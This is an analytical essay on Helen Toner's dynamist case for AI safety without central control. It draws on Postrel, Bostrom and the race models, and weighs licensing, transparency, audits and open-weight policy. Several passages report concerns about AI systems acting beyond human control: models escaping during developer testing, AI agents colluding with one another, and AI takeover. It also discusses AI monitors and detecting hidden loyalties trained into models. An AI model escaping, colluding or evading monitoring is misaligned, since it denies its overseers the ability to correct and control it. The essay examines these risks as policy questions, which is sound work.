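# Helen Toner's argument for a dynamist approach to AI safety

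## Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner's dynamist argument about AI safety concerns whether people can manage the dangers of superhuman AI, meaning AI that outdoes humans at most kinds of mental work, without putting a few institutions in charge of it. Toner is a policy researcher, and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* page lists her as executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the university's think tank on technology and national security. Many people know her only as one of the four OpenAI board members who voted in 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Her essay appeared on 12 May 2025 in AI Frontiers as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* and in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, as *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*.

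Toner took the word "dynamist" from the American journalist Virginia Postrel, whose 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* is about trade, technology and culture in the United States in the 1990s. Toner was surprised to find the book a good guide to the disputes over AI safety in 2023 and 2024.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Toner named biological weapons and hacking as two of the cases people raise most often. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. Concentration of power means that a few people,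 companies or governments hold power that others cannot check.

Central control means giving a few bodies power over who may build, hold or use advanced AI. It might well reduce misuse and loss of control, but it might also concentrate power. Postrel's distinction is relevant to that second possibility.

### A divide that cuts across left and right

Postrel begins with an episode of CNN's *Crossfire*, a debate programme that seated its hosts and guests on the left or right of the screen according to their politics. For the first show of 1995, about the future, the producers put Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against new technologies, on the left, while the conservative columnist Pat Buchanan hosted from the right. The two men were expected to argue but spent the programme agreeing. Both thought the global high-tech economy was destroying jobs and wanted the government to bring the old days back.

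Postrel found the same alliance on trade and immigration. In 1994 Buchanan, Rifkin, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly all signed a letter against the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Four years later the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, asked its members whether it should call for lower net immigration, a cause that Buchanan backed from the right. Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day, supported the measure, but the members voted it down by 60 percent to 40. Postrel argues that these odd coalitions form because their members share a dread of a future nobody controls.

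Stasis is Postrel's name for the regulated, engineered world they want, in which stability and control come first. On her web page for the book, she describes it as a society that changes only with permission from some central authority. Dynamism is the opposite, an open-ended order in which people experiment, compete, criticise one another and correct what fails. Her meaning is narrower than the everyday one, because change alone does not count as dynamism. In C-SPAN's interview *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), she said that people sometimes wrongly thought she favoured every change. She wanted people to be free to try things and others to be free to say those things were bad.

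Stasists are either reactionaries or technocrats. Reactionaries value stability and want to restore and preserve a real or imagined past. Buchanan, for example, looked back fondly on his father's world, where a man kept the same job and home all his life. Technocrats value control. They like progress and new machines, provided that experts decide in advance where they lead. Postrel illustrates this view with Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign promise to build a bridge to the twenty-first century, since engineers design a bridge in advance to connect two known points and nobody can move it afterwards. Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024), an essay on the book from an economics newsletter, adds that stasis is compatible with economic growth as long as the growth is predictable.

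Reactionaries and technocrats were once enemies, but Postrel thinks they now depend on each other. Technocrats set up agencies and permits to steer change, and reactionaries then use them to stop it. Her example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halting most sales of silicone breast implants in 1992. The FDA said makers had to demonstrate safety, although by her account no scientific evidence showed that implants caused serious health problems. She blames campaigners who disapproved of the implants themselves. Her general worry is worth taking seriously even if one doubts her account of this case, because the people who build a permit system do not get to choose who runs it later.

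### Scattered knowledge, and trial and error

Postrel's case against the technocrats rests on the claim that no authority can gather all the facts that matter for running a complex society. Knowledge Problem traces this claim to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The facts are scattered among millions of people, there are too many to collect, and people cannot put much of what they know into words. Postrel told C-SPAN about a debate in Congress over ratings that would let parents block violent television. Speaker after speaker named *Schindler's List*, the Holocaust film, as the kind of serious programme that no one would want to keep from children. The film became the first network broadcast to carry the rating that would have blocked it.

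If nobody can work out the right answers beforehand, people have to find them by trying things. Postrel illustrates this with two stories in *The Bonds of Life*, an article she adapted from the book for Reason, the magazine she then edited. One is about Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues created for home computers in 1985. The programmers wrote all the rules and could change any of them instantly. A few players noticed that a machine in one region sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine in another bought them for 100. They shuttled between the two for hours, did the same with crystal balls, and quintupled the money supply overnight.

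The other story is about fishing at Alanya in Turkey, where overfishing in the 1970s had led to sometimes violent conflict. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade experimenting before they had a rota that gave every boat a turn at every site. The crews more or less policed it themselves, since anyone who took a good spot out of turn would run into the crew whose turn it was. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied the scheme, thought government officials could not have written it without fishing there for an extended period.

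Both stories favor Postrel's argument, though, because Habitat's players could wreck nothing worse than a game currency and the fishers of Alanya had ten years to experiment. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Postrel partly acknowledges this when she asks whether we see mistakes as permanent disasters or as correctable by-products of experiment. Mistakes with haircuts and fishing rotas are plainly correctable, but people disagree about whether mistakes with superhuman AI would be.

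### The five dynamist rules

Postrel does not want people to experiment without rules. She looked at markets, science, adaptable buildings and computer programs that imitate evolution, and asked what their rules had in common. She came up with five features. In plain words, dynamist rules:

1. let people, alone or in groups, act on what they themselves know;
2. deal in simple, general units and let people combine them in many ways;
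3. let people make promises that others can understand, rely on over time and enforce;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
5. provide a broad framework inside which people can set up more detailed rules of their own, and let those sets of rules compete.

Hairdressing, one of Postrel's examples in the Reason article, shows what they mean in practice. When the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques he had spent his career getting rid of. A law that let people act on their own knowledge would have left the choice of technique to him and his customers. Three decades later JoAnne Cornwell, who did only African-style braiding and locking, sued California over a licence whose requirements centred on chemical treatments. The state had written one fixed idea of hairdressing into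 its rules. A law based on general units, such as a seller, a buyer and a service, would cover braids as easily as perms.

The remaining rules also apply to hair salons. Two stylists who want to open a salon together need a lease and an agreement on sharing the takings, both enforceable in court. Otherwise, each would go into business only with relatives. Rivals must be free to open across the street, and unhappy customers must be free to tell everyone about their haircuts. Competition is also a form of criticism, and Postrel remarks that a braiding salon makes an argument about beauty as well as earning a profit. A chain may require all its branches to offer the same few cuts, much as McDonald's wants its fries to taste the same everywhere. A dynamist can accept such a rigid rule because a stylist who hates it can leave for a salon with different rules.

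That salon depends on a good deal of law. Postrel rejects as nonsense her opponents' frequent claim that people who object to detailed regulation want a society with no rules at all. Her best evidence comes from Peru, which suffered from both bad law and a lack of good law. The economist Hernando de Soto and his team found that opening a small garment factory there legally took 289 days and 11 permits, and cost 32 times the monthly minimum wage. Poor Peruvians went ahead without the permits and built almost half of Lima's housing. But working outside the law left them without secure title or enforceable contracts, so they could not mortgage their land to start a business, and a man with a button-making machine could not count on keeping a partner who knew the buyers.

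Some of the laws Postrel wants in *The Bonds of Life* must be backed by force. She approves of British authorities enforcing the law against Luddite violence and protecting the novelist Salman Rushdie from religious vigilantes. She also holds that nobody should get to run experiments while sheltered from the effects of failure. A hair stylist who botches a haircut bears those effects by losing the customer, but this is much harder to arrange when a failure would mainly harm strangers. Postrel cautions that nobody can fully apply these principles to a particular system without understanding it, and that caution applies to anyone extending them to AI.

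### Why Toner prefers this distinction to the usual ones

In 2023 and 2024, critics heavily attacked the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and advocates who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Toner thinks there is plenty in it to criticise, but she found two of the most common complaints misplaced.

The first, that safety advocates are against technology, doesn't match the ones Toner knows, who are nerds and early adopters with great enthusiasm for the industrial revolution. The second, that they are "safetyists" who want to get rid of every risk no matter what is given up, fits badly with the way they reason. Many have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they like to judge a choice by its expected value, which is the sum of the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. People who reason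 this way will take a bet that probably fails if the possible gain is large enough, as a venture capitalist does. Toner is relying on her own acquaintances rather than a survey, but she knows many people in the field and once worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in the same movement.

Postrel's distinction shifts the disagreement to who gets to decide. Someone can love machines, accept high risks and still want the government to license frontier models, or want a single careful project to build superhuman AI on everyone's behalf. A critic who also loves machines would object to how little that person leaves to decentralised experiment, not to their attitude to technology. Postrel had already dismissed "technophile and technophobe" as one-dimensional labels, along with optimist and pessimist. Toner doesn't use Postrel's split between reactionaries and technocrats,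 which is a pity, because the technocrat, who welcomes the future as long as somebody is in charge of it, is by far the closer match for such a person.

Toner calls some of the policies that AI safety advocates favour stasist, along with something in the community's general tone, but not AI safety itself. The word implies disapproval, since Postrel wrote as a partisan of dynamism. Her examples of technocracy include compulsory air bags and the FDA's approval process for medical products, and readers who are glad of both will not think a policy refuted because someone has called it stasist. Toner wants only to be able to object to central control while agreeing with its supporters that misuse and loss of control could be catastrophic.

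## The case for central control and Toner's objection

Supporters of central control think some technologies, perhaps including superhuman AI, are so dangerous that civilisation might not survive the first mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes largely to luck.

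His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the alternative history, physicists find that anyone can release the same energy with some glass, some metal and an electric current. Only a few people in the world would want to blow up a city, but those few could do it.

Whether such a discovery would be fatal depends on how the world is governed. Bostrom calls the current state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and no world body can reliably stop states from damaging the common good. People's motives also vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will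 eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of this condition.

Surveillance is Bostrom's answer to the first weakness. If one person can build a city-destroying weapon at home, punishing them afterwards is useless, so the authorities have to see the preparations and step in. In the passage Toner quotes, he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention does, presumably because there would be no time to build it afterwards. Other black balls need other remedies, such as stronger global governance for a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first.

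The argument for watching everybody applies to a technology that is devastating, cheap, easy to use in private and hard to defend against. An open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a new plague might fit that description, but a model that runs only in its developer's data centre does not, because the authorities could watch the data centre instead.

### Why fewer projects might be safer

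The urn is mostly about the people who use a technology, but a separate argument concerns the people who build it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman mathematically modelled several teams competing to build a transformative AI first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their set-up. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

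A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. If a rival wins safely, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has 0.9, its nearest rival has 0.7, and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 0.4, and the rival could beat it with any safety below 0.3. The rival would do so because a nearly 30 percent chance of a safe victory is better than none. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and accepting an 80 percent chance of disaster. If each team considered a rival's win half as good as its own, the rival would have less reason to gamble and the leader could choose a safety of 0.4. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead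 divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second best of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is then 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 91 percent for ten. A team with no rivals could choose full safety and bring the risk to zero. Going from one project to two therefore adds far more danger than going from two to ten, which helps explain why people who think this way often want exactly one.

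The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the teams choose once and can't strike a deal, and that more safety always means less speed. The lone team is safe only because full precautions are certain to work in the model and a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on them. A real monopolist might be careless or wrong about what is safe. The model also leaves out everyone outside the race, so it counts no harm to them from a safe victory, whoever wins.

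*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a newer model in which competitors keep racing however large the potential catastrophe is. In standard investment theory, a rational competitor waits when a mistake would be very damaging. But in this model competitors also lose by coming second, and holding back offers little protection because the catastrophe hits everyone, whoever causes it. Two competitors are enough for such a race, so the argument supports a single project or a binding agreement better than it supports merely having fewer companies.

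Supporters of fewer projects also have practical reasons. If the leading developers came close to AGI (AI about as capable as people across most mental work) without yet knowing how to make it do what they intend, two developers could agree to slow down more easily than ten. A government would also have fewer companies to inspect. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, added a historical reason. In the 2000s, people in this field mostly expected an AI to improve itself very quickly, perhaps without much computing power, which would leave control concentrated regardless of what anyone wanted. Far fewer people are confident of that now, he said, but assumptions from that period are hard to remove.

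They survive, for example, in the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", the end state they are working towards and how they expect to reach it. Nearly all the theories Toner has heard involve a single project building AGI. In some, the project is international or led by the United States, and in others "the good AGI lab wins". She thinks it is a mistake to fixate on one outcome chosen in advance, though she does not object to working backwards from a goal.

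### Licensing, dropped and revived

Licensing is a milder form of central control, since several companies can hold a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the paper that introduced the idea for AI, presented it as one option among several. But according to Toner, the policy people most worried about human extinction treated licences for training frontier models as their standard recommendation for months. In August 2023 she helped organise two workshops on how such a regime could work. The conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time, and by May 2025 she was describing the push for licensing as short-lived.

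Licensing has since been proposed again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff announced that he was introducing the bill on 3 December 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. As of 5 December it was not law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, Schiff will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

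Schiff had explained why he wanted binding rules a few months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and had failed, and that developers were now losing control of AI agents that colluded with one another. Three days later, a coalition of advocacy groups made a similar case to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. The groups asked for mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They did not ask for licences, and they wanted states to stay free to add stricter rules, so binding rules need not put every decision in one place.

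Schiff's MONITOR Act would also have the government step in later than the 2023 proposal, requiring approval before a model is released rather than a licence to train it. This helps prevent misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. It does much less about loss of control, since a model can escape while its developer is still testing it, and the groups behind the ARI letter complained about incidents with unreleased models. A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, addresses that risk. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before even internal use, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. It is also much more centralised than the MONITOR Act, under which independent organisations would do the testing.

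Something like a licence for AI models may already exist. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's framework for these models a de facto licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes the framework as voluntary and reports that the White House finalised it in August 2026 without publishing it. For a dynamist, this is about the worst way to run a permit system, because outsiders can't criticise rules they haven't seen. A public statute would be better in that respect, even one that Postrel would call stasist.

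### "Then what?"

Toner told 80,000 Hours that she sees the logic of having fewer developers, but she objects that a single project could be dangerous even if it went well. If its AI stayed under control and nobody used it to make a plague, a very small number of people would still hold an incredibly powerful technology. She says small groups with that much power have historically been bad for everyone else, and that the people who tell her their theories of victory usually leave this problem to be solved later.

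She doesn't go through the historical cases, and one could object that they are a poor guide to a world with superhuman AI. But AI might well make the record worse. Wiblin pointed out in the same interview that a coup has always needed human collaborators, some of whom may refuse. Military machines that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. A group that seized power with them could be very hard to remove, which is why people in AI safety talk about "stable totalitarianism".

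That phrase is not new, but Toner thinks people began treating it as a reason to doubt central control only fairly recently. She credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, with pressing the point inside the community. Outside it, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard takes powerful AI seriously and argues that centralised power is more dangerous than misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that pursues goals nobody intended.

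Licensing can cause the same problem more slowly. Toner warned on 80,000 Hours that very strict requirements, even well-meant ones, can make entry so hard that the regulator ends up protecting a few established companies from competition. Postrel made much the same complaint about hairdressers' licences, but AI licensing could also give the protected companies military power.

Toner calls her view more pessimistic than the one some listeners attribute to her, that AI will be fine if everyone is free to build it. She doesn't think concentrating power is the solution, and she doubts that spreading it as widely as possible is either, so she is looking for a middle way, which she says is really hard to find. A catastrophe that kills or disempowers everybody would leave no open society to protect. But she writes in her essay that "we haven't succeeded" if people avoid the catastrophe by massively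 concentrating power.

Toner therefore doesn't rule out central control. She wants anyone who thinks it necessary to be alarmed by that conclusion, and to explain what evidence shows the danger is bad enough, what safeguards would bind whoever is in charge, and how power would later be dispersed again. These demands are reasonable, and the last is probably the hardest to meet, because the people giving up power would by then be the most powerful in the world.

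### Her reply on black balls

Toner calls *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* "probably my least favorite existential risk paper of all time", though she allows that Bostrom, as a philosopher, may have been exploring possibilities rather than prescribing a policy. The paper partly supports that charitable reading, since Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others, and admits that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves. Toner objects more to the paper's influence. She hears the idea that only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology in many parts of the AI safety community, though certainly not all of them.

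When Toner criticises Bostrom's paper, people tend to ask whether she thinks black balls aren't real or that society could handle them without central control. Her first answer is that if they are real, we are probably doomed. This is her weakest reply. Bostrom argues that surveillance might save a civilisation that would otherwise be doomed, so a supporter could share her pessimism and see it as a stronger reason for surveillance.

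Her second answer is that people fixate on solutions for a world with black balls and seem not to care how bad those solutions would be in a world without any. This is a good expected-value argument, a kind her opponents favor. Worldwide surveillance would harm everyone from the day it was switched on, but it would help only if a black ball turned up and the system caught it.

She also doubts that most dangerous inventions are black. A few may be, she thinks, but there are probably many more dark grey ones, whose danger depends on how society is organised, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as black from the start. Nuclear weapons seem to be dark grey because, unlike the home-made bomb Bostrom imagines, they need rare materials. Toner told 80,000 Hours that a massive international treaty and a huge monitoring apparatus clearly reduced the risk. These measures took a lot of central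 control, but it was aimed at one technology and didn't require surveillance inside everyone's home. Her reply depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons, though, and an AI that copied itself across the internet would be harder to count than warheads.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

The value of central control depends on how likely disaster is without it, and people disagree enormously about that. In the interview, recorded in September 2025, Wiblin said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. People near the 50 percent end see concentrated power as regrettable but necessary, while people near the 0.1 percent end think it creates far more risk than it removes.

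A simple calculation shows how both can be reasoning correctly. The figures are illustrative, except for the range, which is Wiblin's. Suppose central control halves the risk of losing control but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Risk of losing control without central control | Same risk with central control | Added risk of tyranny | Total with central control | Effect of central control |
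|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 20 points better |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% | no difference |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% | 5.05% | 4.95 points worse |

The break-even point is the added risk of tyranny divided by the share of the original risk that central control removes. Here that is 5 percent divided by one half, or 10 percent. If central control removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only to people who put the danger above 25 percent. If it halved the risk but raised the risk of tyranny by 25 percentage points, even someone at the top of Wiblin's range would see no net benefit.

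Toner would probably object first to the figure of 5 points for added risk. Given what she says about the historical record, she might well want a higher number, and she certainly wouldn't accept a fixed one, since the risk depends on the safeguards she is asking for. If good safeguards cut the added risk to 1 point, the break-even point would fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. Many more people could then agree with supporters of central control, which gives those supporters a strong reason of their own to meet her demands.

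She might also question the halving. She doesn't expect nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading beyond a few trusted holders, to work against misuse for long. That doesn't show that central control would fail to prevent loss of control, but it is a reason not to assume that it would succeed. She also thinks AI may concentrate power even without any safety policy, because building it costs so much. Some of the tyranny attributed to central control in the table might then happen anyway, which would make the case for central control stronger than the table suggests.

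She would disagree most with the choice itself. She told 80,000 Hours that the future is very unlikely to follow either of two predetermined paths, and she wants people to keep gathering evidence about the risks and stay ready to change course. A table with fixed probabilities doesn't allow for that. It also leaves out any policy that would reduce one danger without adding to the other, and Wiblin thinks people have put too little effort into finding such policies.

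## What Toner proposes instead

Toner's essay suggests several policies that might reduce one danger without adding to another, but it doesn't offer a complete plan. Where readers would expect solutions, she writes, "I don't really have them." She mainly offers a new description of the goal and uses it to pick out existing policies worth supporting.

### Why a thriving AI economy would not be enough

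Toner expects many people in AI safety to reply that everyone obviously wants dynamism, but that it is no use to people who are dead or totally disempowered. She agrees, and suggests that people think less about safety as such and more about what could end a dynamic future. Someone could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI systems could take over. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. Even without an attack, humans might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer steer their own future.

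Toner can therefore judge both the dangers and the proposed remedies, including concentrated power, by whether they leave people able to experiment, adjust and take risks. She doubts that a world meeting this standard would look much like today's liberal democracies, and thinks it would more likely differ from the present as much as the present differs from feudalism.

Postrel's idea needs an addition before it can serve as that standard. If AI systems ran every company in an economy, each company could still act on what it knows, buy computing power in standard units, make contracts that AI judges enforce, undercut its rivals and join whichever trade association has the best rules. That economy would follow all five dynamist rules, yet humans might own nothing and decide nothing. Toner therefore makes human agency an explicit part of dynamism. She admits that Postrel doesn't write about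 agency directly, but thinks the book makes clear that Postrel wouldn't celebrate a world where wealthy corporations create and compete while most people can't take part.

Toner adds in a footnote that without this condition, dynamism leads naturally to the outlook of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. She borrows Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children, a marvellous place with nobody to enjoy it. She thinks such a future would be much easier to achieve and much less appealing.

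The addition seems fair to Postrel, whose examples are about people such as hair braiders and fishermen. But it changes the theory more than Toner acknowledges, because Postrel's rules set a procedure and leave the result open, while "humans stay in charge" is a result. This matters most for the gradual surrender of influence, which free people following dynamist rules could cause themselves. A shopkeeper might let an AI set prices because the shop across the street does and is winning customers. Competition, which Postrel's fourth rule protects, would push both shopkeepers to give up control. In a military example, Toner told 80,000 Hours that armies have an incentive to hand autonomy to machines because speed is a huge advantage in managing a battle.

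Toner names no specific remedy for this in her essay, but she clearly still worries about people losing their place. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, covered in IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026), she urged the government not to dismiss AI companies' statements that they are doing all they can to replace human labour. She was sceptical of some of the companies' timelines but thought it very possible that they would succeed within ten years.

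### Matching policies to Postrel's rules

The first policy Toner lists is transparency, which she matches to three of the rules. It lets people act on better information (rule 1), helps outsiders hold developers to their promises (rule 3), and gives critics something to criticise (rule 4). A transparency law could require developers to report accidents and to publish how they manage risks and how they intend their models to behave. IFP, a think tank on science and technology policy, wants Congress to impose such requirements on companies that use AI to automate AI research.

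Transparency laws can easily miss important developments, such as the use of AI to build AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about this kind of automation. According to a summary by CSET, the centre Toner runs, the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies to know how far the automation has gone. Some governments had recently passed transparency laws for frontier AI, but those laws didn't focus on it.

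A developer also can't disclose what it doesn't know. Toner told 80,000 Hours that people basically have to try a system in a new setting to find out whether it will succeed or fail there. She therefore wants more investment in the basic science of AI, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Wiblin added that a method for detecting goals a model had picked up accidentally might also detect a secret loyalty someone had trained into it. The same research would then help against both AI takeover and a human coup, perhaps the clearest case in the interview of a policy with no trade-off between the two. Transparency does little to prevent misuse, because knowing that a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't stop anyone from using it that way.

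Toner puts whistleblower protections under the same three rules. An engineer who saw her company ignoring its published safety limits could tell a regulator or a journalist without losing her job, which would make it harder for the company to lie in its disclosures. But the policy depends on employees noticing problems, and fewer will be in a position to do so if AI systems take over most of a company's research. It also does nothing to stop humans from gradually giving up influence to AI, because that could happen entirely in the open.

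Third-party audits help people make credible commitments and enforce them (rule 3). Toner thinks they could also be a kind of nested framework (rule 5). For example, a law might require every frontier developer to have an outsider check its safety claims, but let auditors compete over how to do it. This competition could work badly, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. The law would therefore need a minimum standard for audits, which somebody would have to set.

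The commitments would also need to be enforceable, as Postrel's third rule requires. The AI accord that the White House reached with leading companies in autumn 2026 includes independent evaluators, but as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out, it doesn't compel companies to use them. A pledge that a company can drop without penalty doesn't meet Postrel's standard. Even a compulsory audit would do little about misuse of an open-weight model after release, since users can alter the model that the auditor tested.

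Transparency, whistleblowing and audits all monitor companies, which may not be the most likely source of a power grab. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These figures rest largely on one pseudonymous writer's gut feeling, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the reasoning reveals a gap in Toner's list, because a president who wanted to use AI to stay in power could classify the disclosures and prosecute the whistleblower.

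Open-weight models do more about this gap, because they let people use AI without approval from the government or a company. Toner matches them to rules 1 and 4. A university laboratory can test such a model and publish its flaws without the developer's permission. A small company can adapt one for its customers, and the developer can't later take it away. Open-weight models still spread power unevenly, though, since someone who can afford to run one copy has far less power than a government running a million.

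Open-weight models also make misuse easier, and nobody can recall them once they are released. For this reason, Toner wants some "precautionary friction" before a developer openly releases a frontier model. She calls this a narrow exception to the broader value of open AI. She doesn't say how long the delay should be or who would impose it.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, gives some of the detail. It recommends assessing systems and defining safety thresholds, then adding safeguards and investing in society's resilience. It also warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. This is hard to do after release because an open-weight model can run on its user's own machine. Monitoring everyone who ran one would come close to the surveillance that Toner dislikes in Bostrom's paper, so the friction she proposes has to come before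 release.

The friction may also help only briefly. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability, recent open-weight models from China performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Delaying only American developers would achieve little if a comparable Chinese model came out in the meantime.

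Toner also recommends differential technological development, or defensive accelerationism, which means deliberately building technologies that help people manage the problems other technologies cause. In the interview she mentioned defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. She calls this approach a good bet but says she can't easily match it to any of Postrel's five rules.

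The mismatch is probably more than an oversight in Postrel's list, because her rules don't favour one invention over another, while differential development requires somebody to decide which should come first. If a single agency decided, the policy would be technocratic in Postrel's sense. Many separate funders with different ideas about defence would fit her theory better, although they might leave gaps that no one felt responsible for. Differential development is mainly useful against misuse and AI takeover. It does much less to stop a government from seizing power, since a government could use good defensive technology for its own purposes.

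### A middle way without an end state

These proposals are not a full solution, and Toner told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that she doesn't really know how to avoid an extreme concentration of power. Her best hope for a middle way between concentration and maximum diffusion is that, by luck, AI develops gradually enough for slower developers to catch up and doesn't produce dangers so large that only a few people could safely manage them.

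If, by luck, the only problem were that AI is expensive to build, governments could also use ordinary policies such as taxes and antitrust law to spread the power around. Toner acknowledges that these policies wouldn't solve the safety problems. She would also like more of the public to understand AI, and workers, including those at frontier companies, to have a say in how it develops.

Some of her other work fits awkwardly with this position. CSET's research supported US export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and the US government later restricted sales of the chips as well. Wiblin asked whether fear of concentrated power counts against strict controls, since allies with little computing power might be at the mercy of the United States. Toner said he was probably right in direction but that she hadn't thought about it much, though her own worries about concentrated power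 give her reason to.

Toner thinks AI safety people are too quick to reject anything short of a full solution. She suspects that a background in mathematics, computer science or philosophy makes them want an answer they can prove is adequate. She would rather prepare a range of measures in advance, watch closely how AI develops and use whichever measures fit. Wiblin replied that people who insist on a full solution do so because they think loss of control is overwhelmingly likely and the technical problems are overwhelmingly hard. If they are right, partial measures will fail no matter how many are prepared.

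She also thinks it is a mistake to imagine a full solution, because that implies a final state in which someone has fixed the problem. Success might just mean getting through a period of acute risk into a world that is still open and free. That goal is modest and appealing, but it is unclear why the period would end, since a dynamic society keeps inventing things and some of them may be as dangerous as AI. Supporters of central control could also use the idea to argue for concentrating power only until the acute risk has passed. Toner would presumably repeat her earlier demand that they explain how anyone would disperse the power again.

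Toner writes that aiming for dynamism may not be very different from aiming for "human flourishing" or "democracy", except that it makes the downsides more explicit. Decentralisation is messy, and people who take risks sometimes fail.

Toner's main public work in 2026 has been on more specific subjects. *When AI Builds AI* appeared in January, and CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) notes that she spoke to TIME about the same subject in August. Between the two, she testified to the Senate. CSET (2026) summarises her testimony as advice on keeping America's advantage while strengthening security against Chinese "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. The January report develops the transparency policy on her dynamist list. The testimony is harder to reconcile with that list, since distillation is one of the ways advanced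 capabilities spread.

### Humility and permissionless innovation

Lizka Vaintrob discussed Toner's essay three weeks after it appeared, in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post that she described as very rough. She says two outlooks pull her in opposite directions. One is about getting things done, which sometimes means seeking influence and making high-stakes decisions. The other is about humility and wariness of power. She was moving towards the second, partly because she had watched people seek influence for more or less altruistic reasons and then, she felt, not use it as they had said they would.

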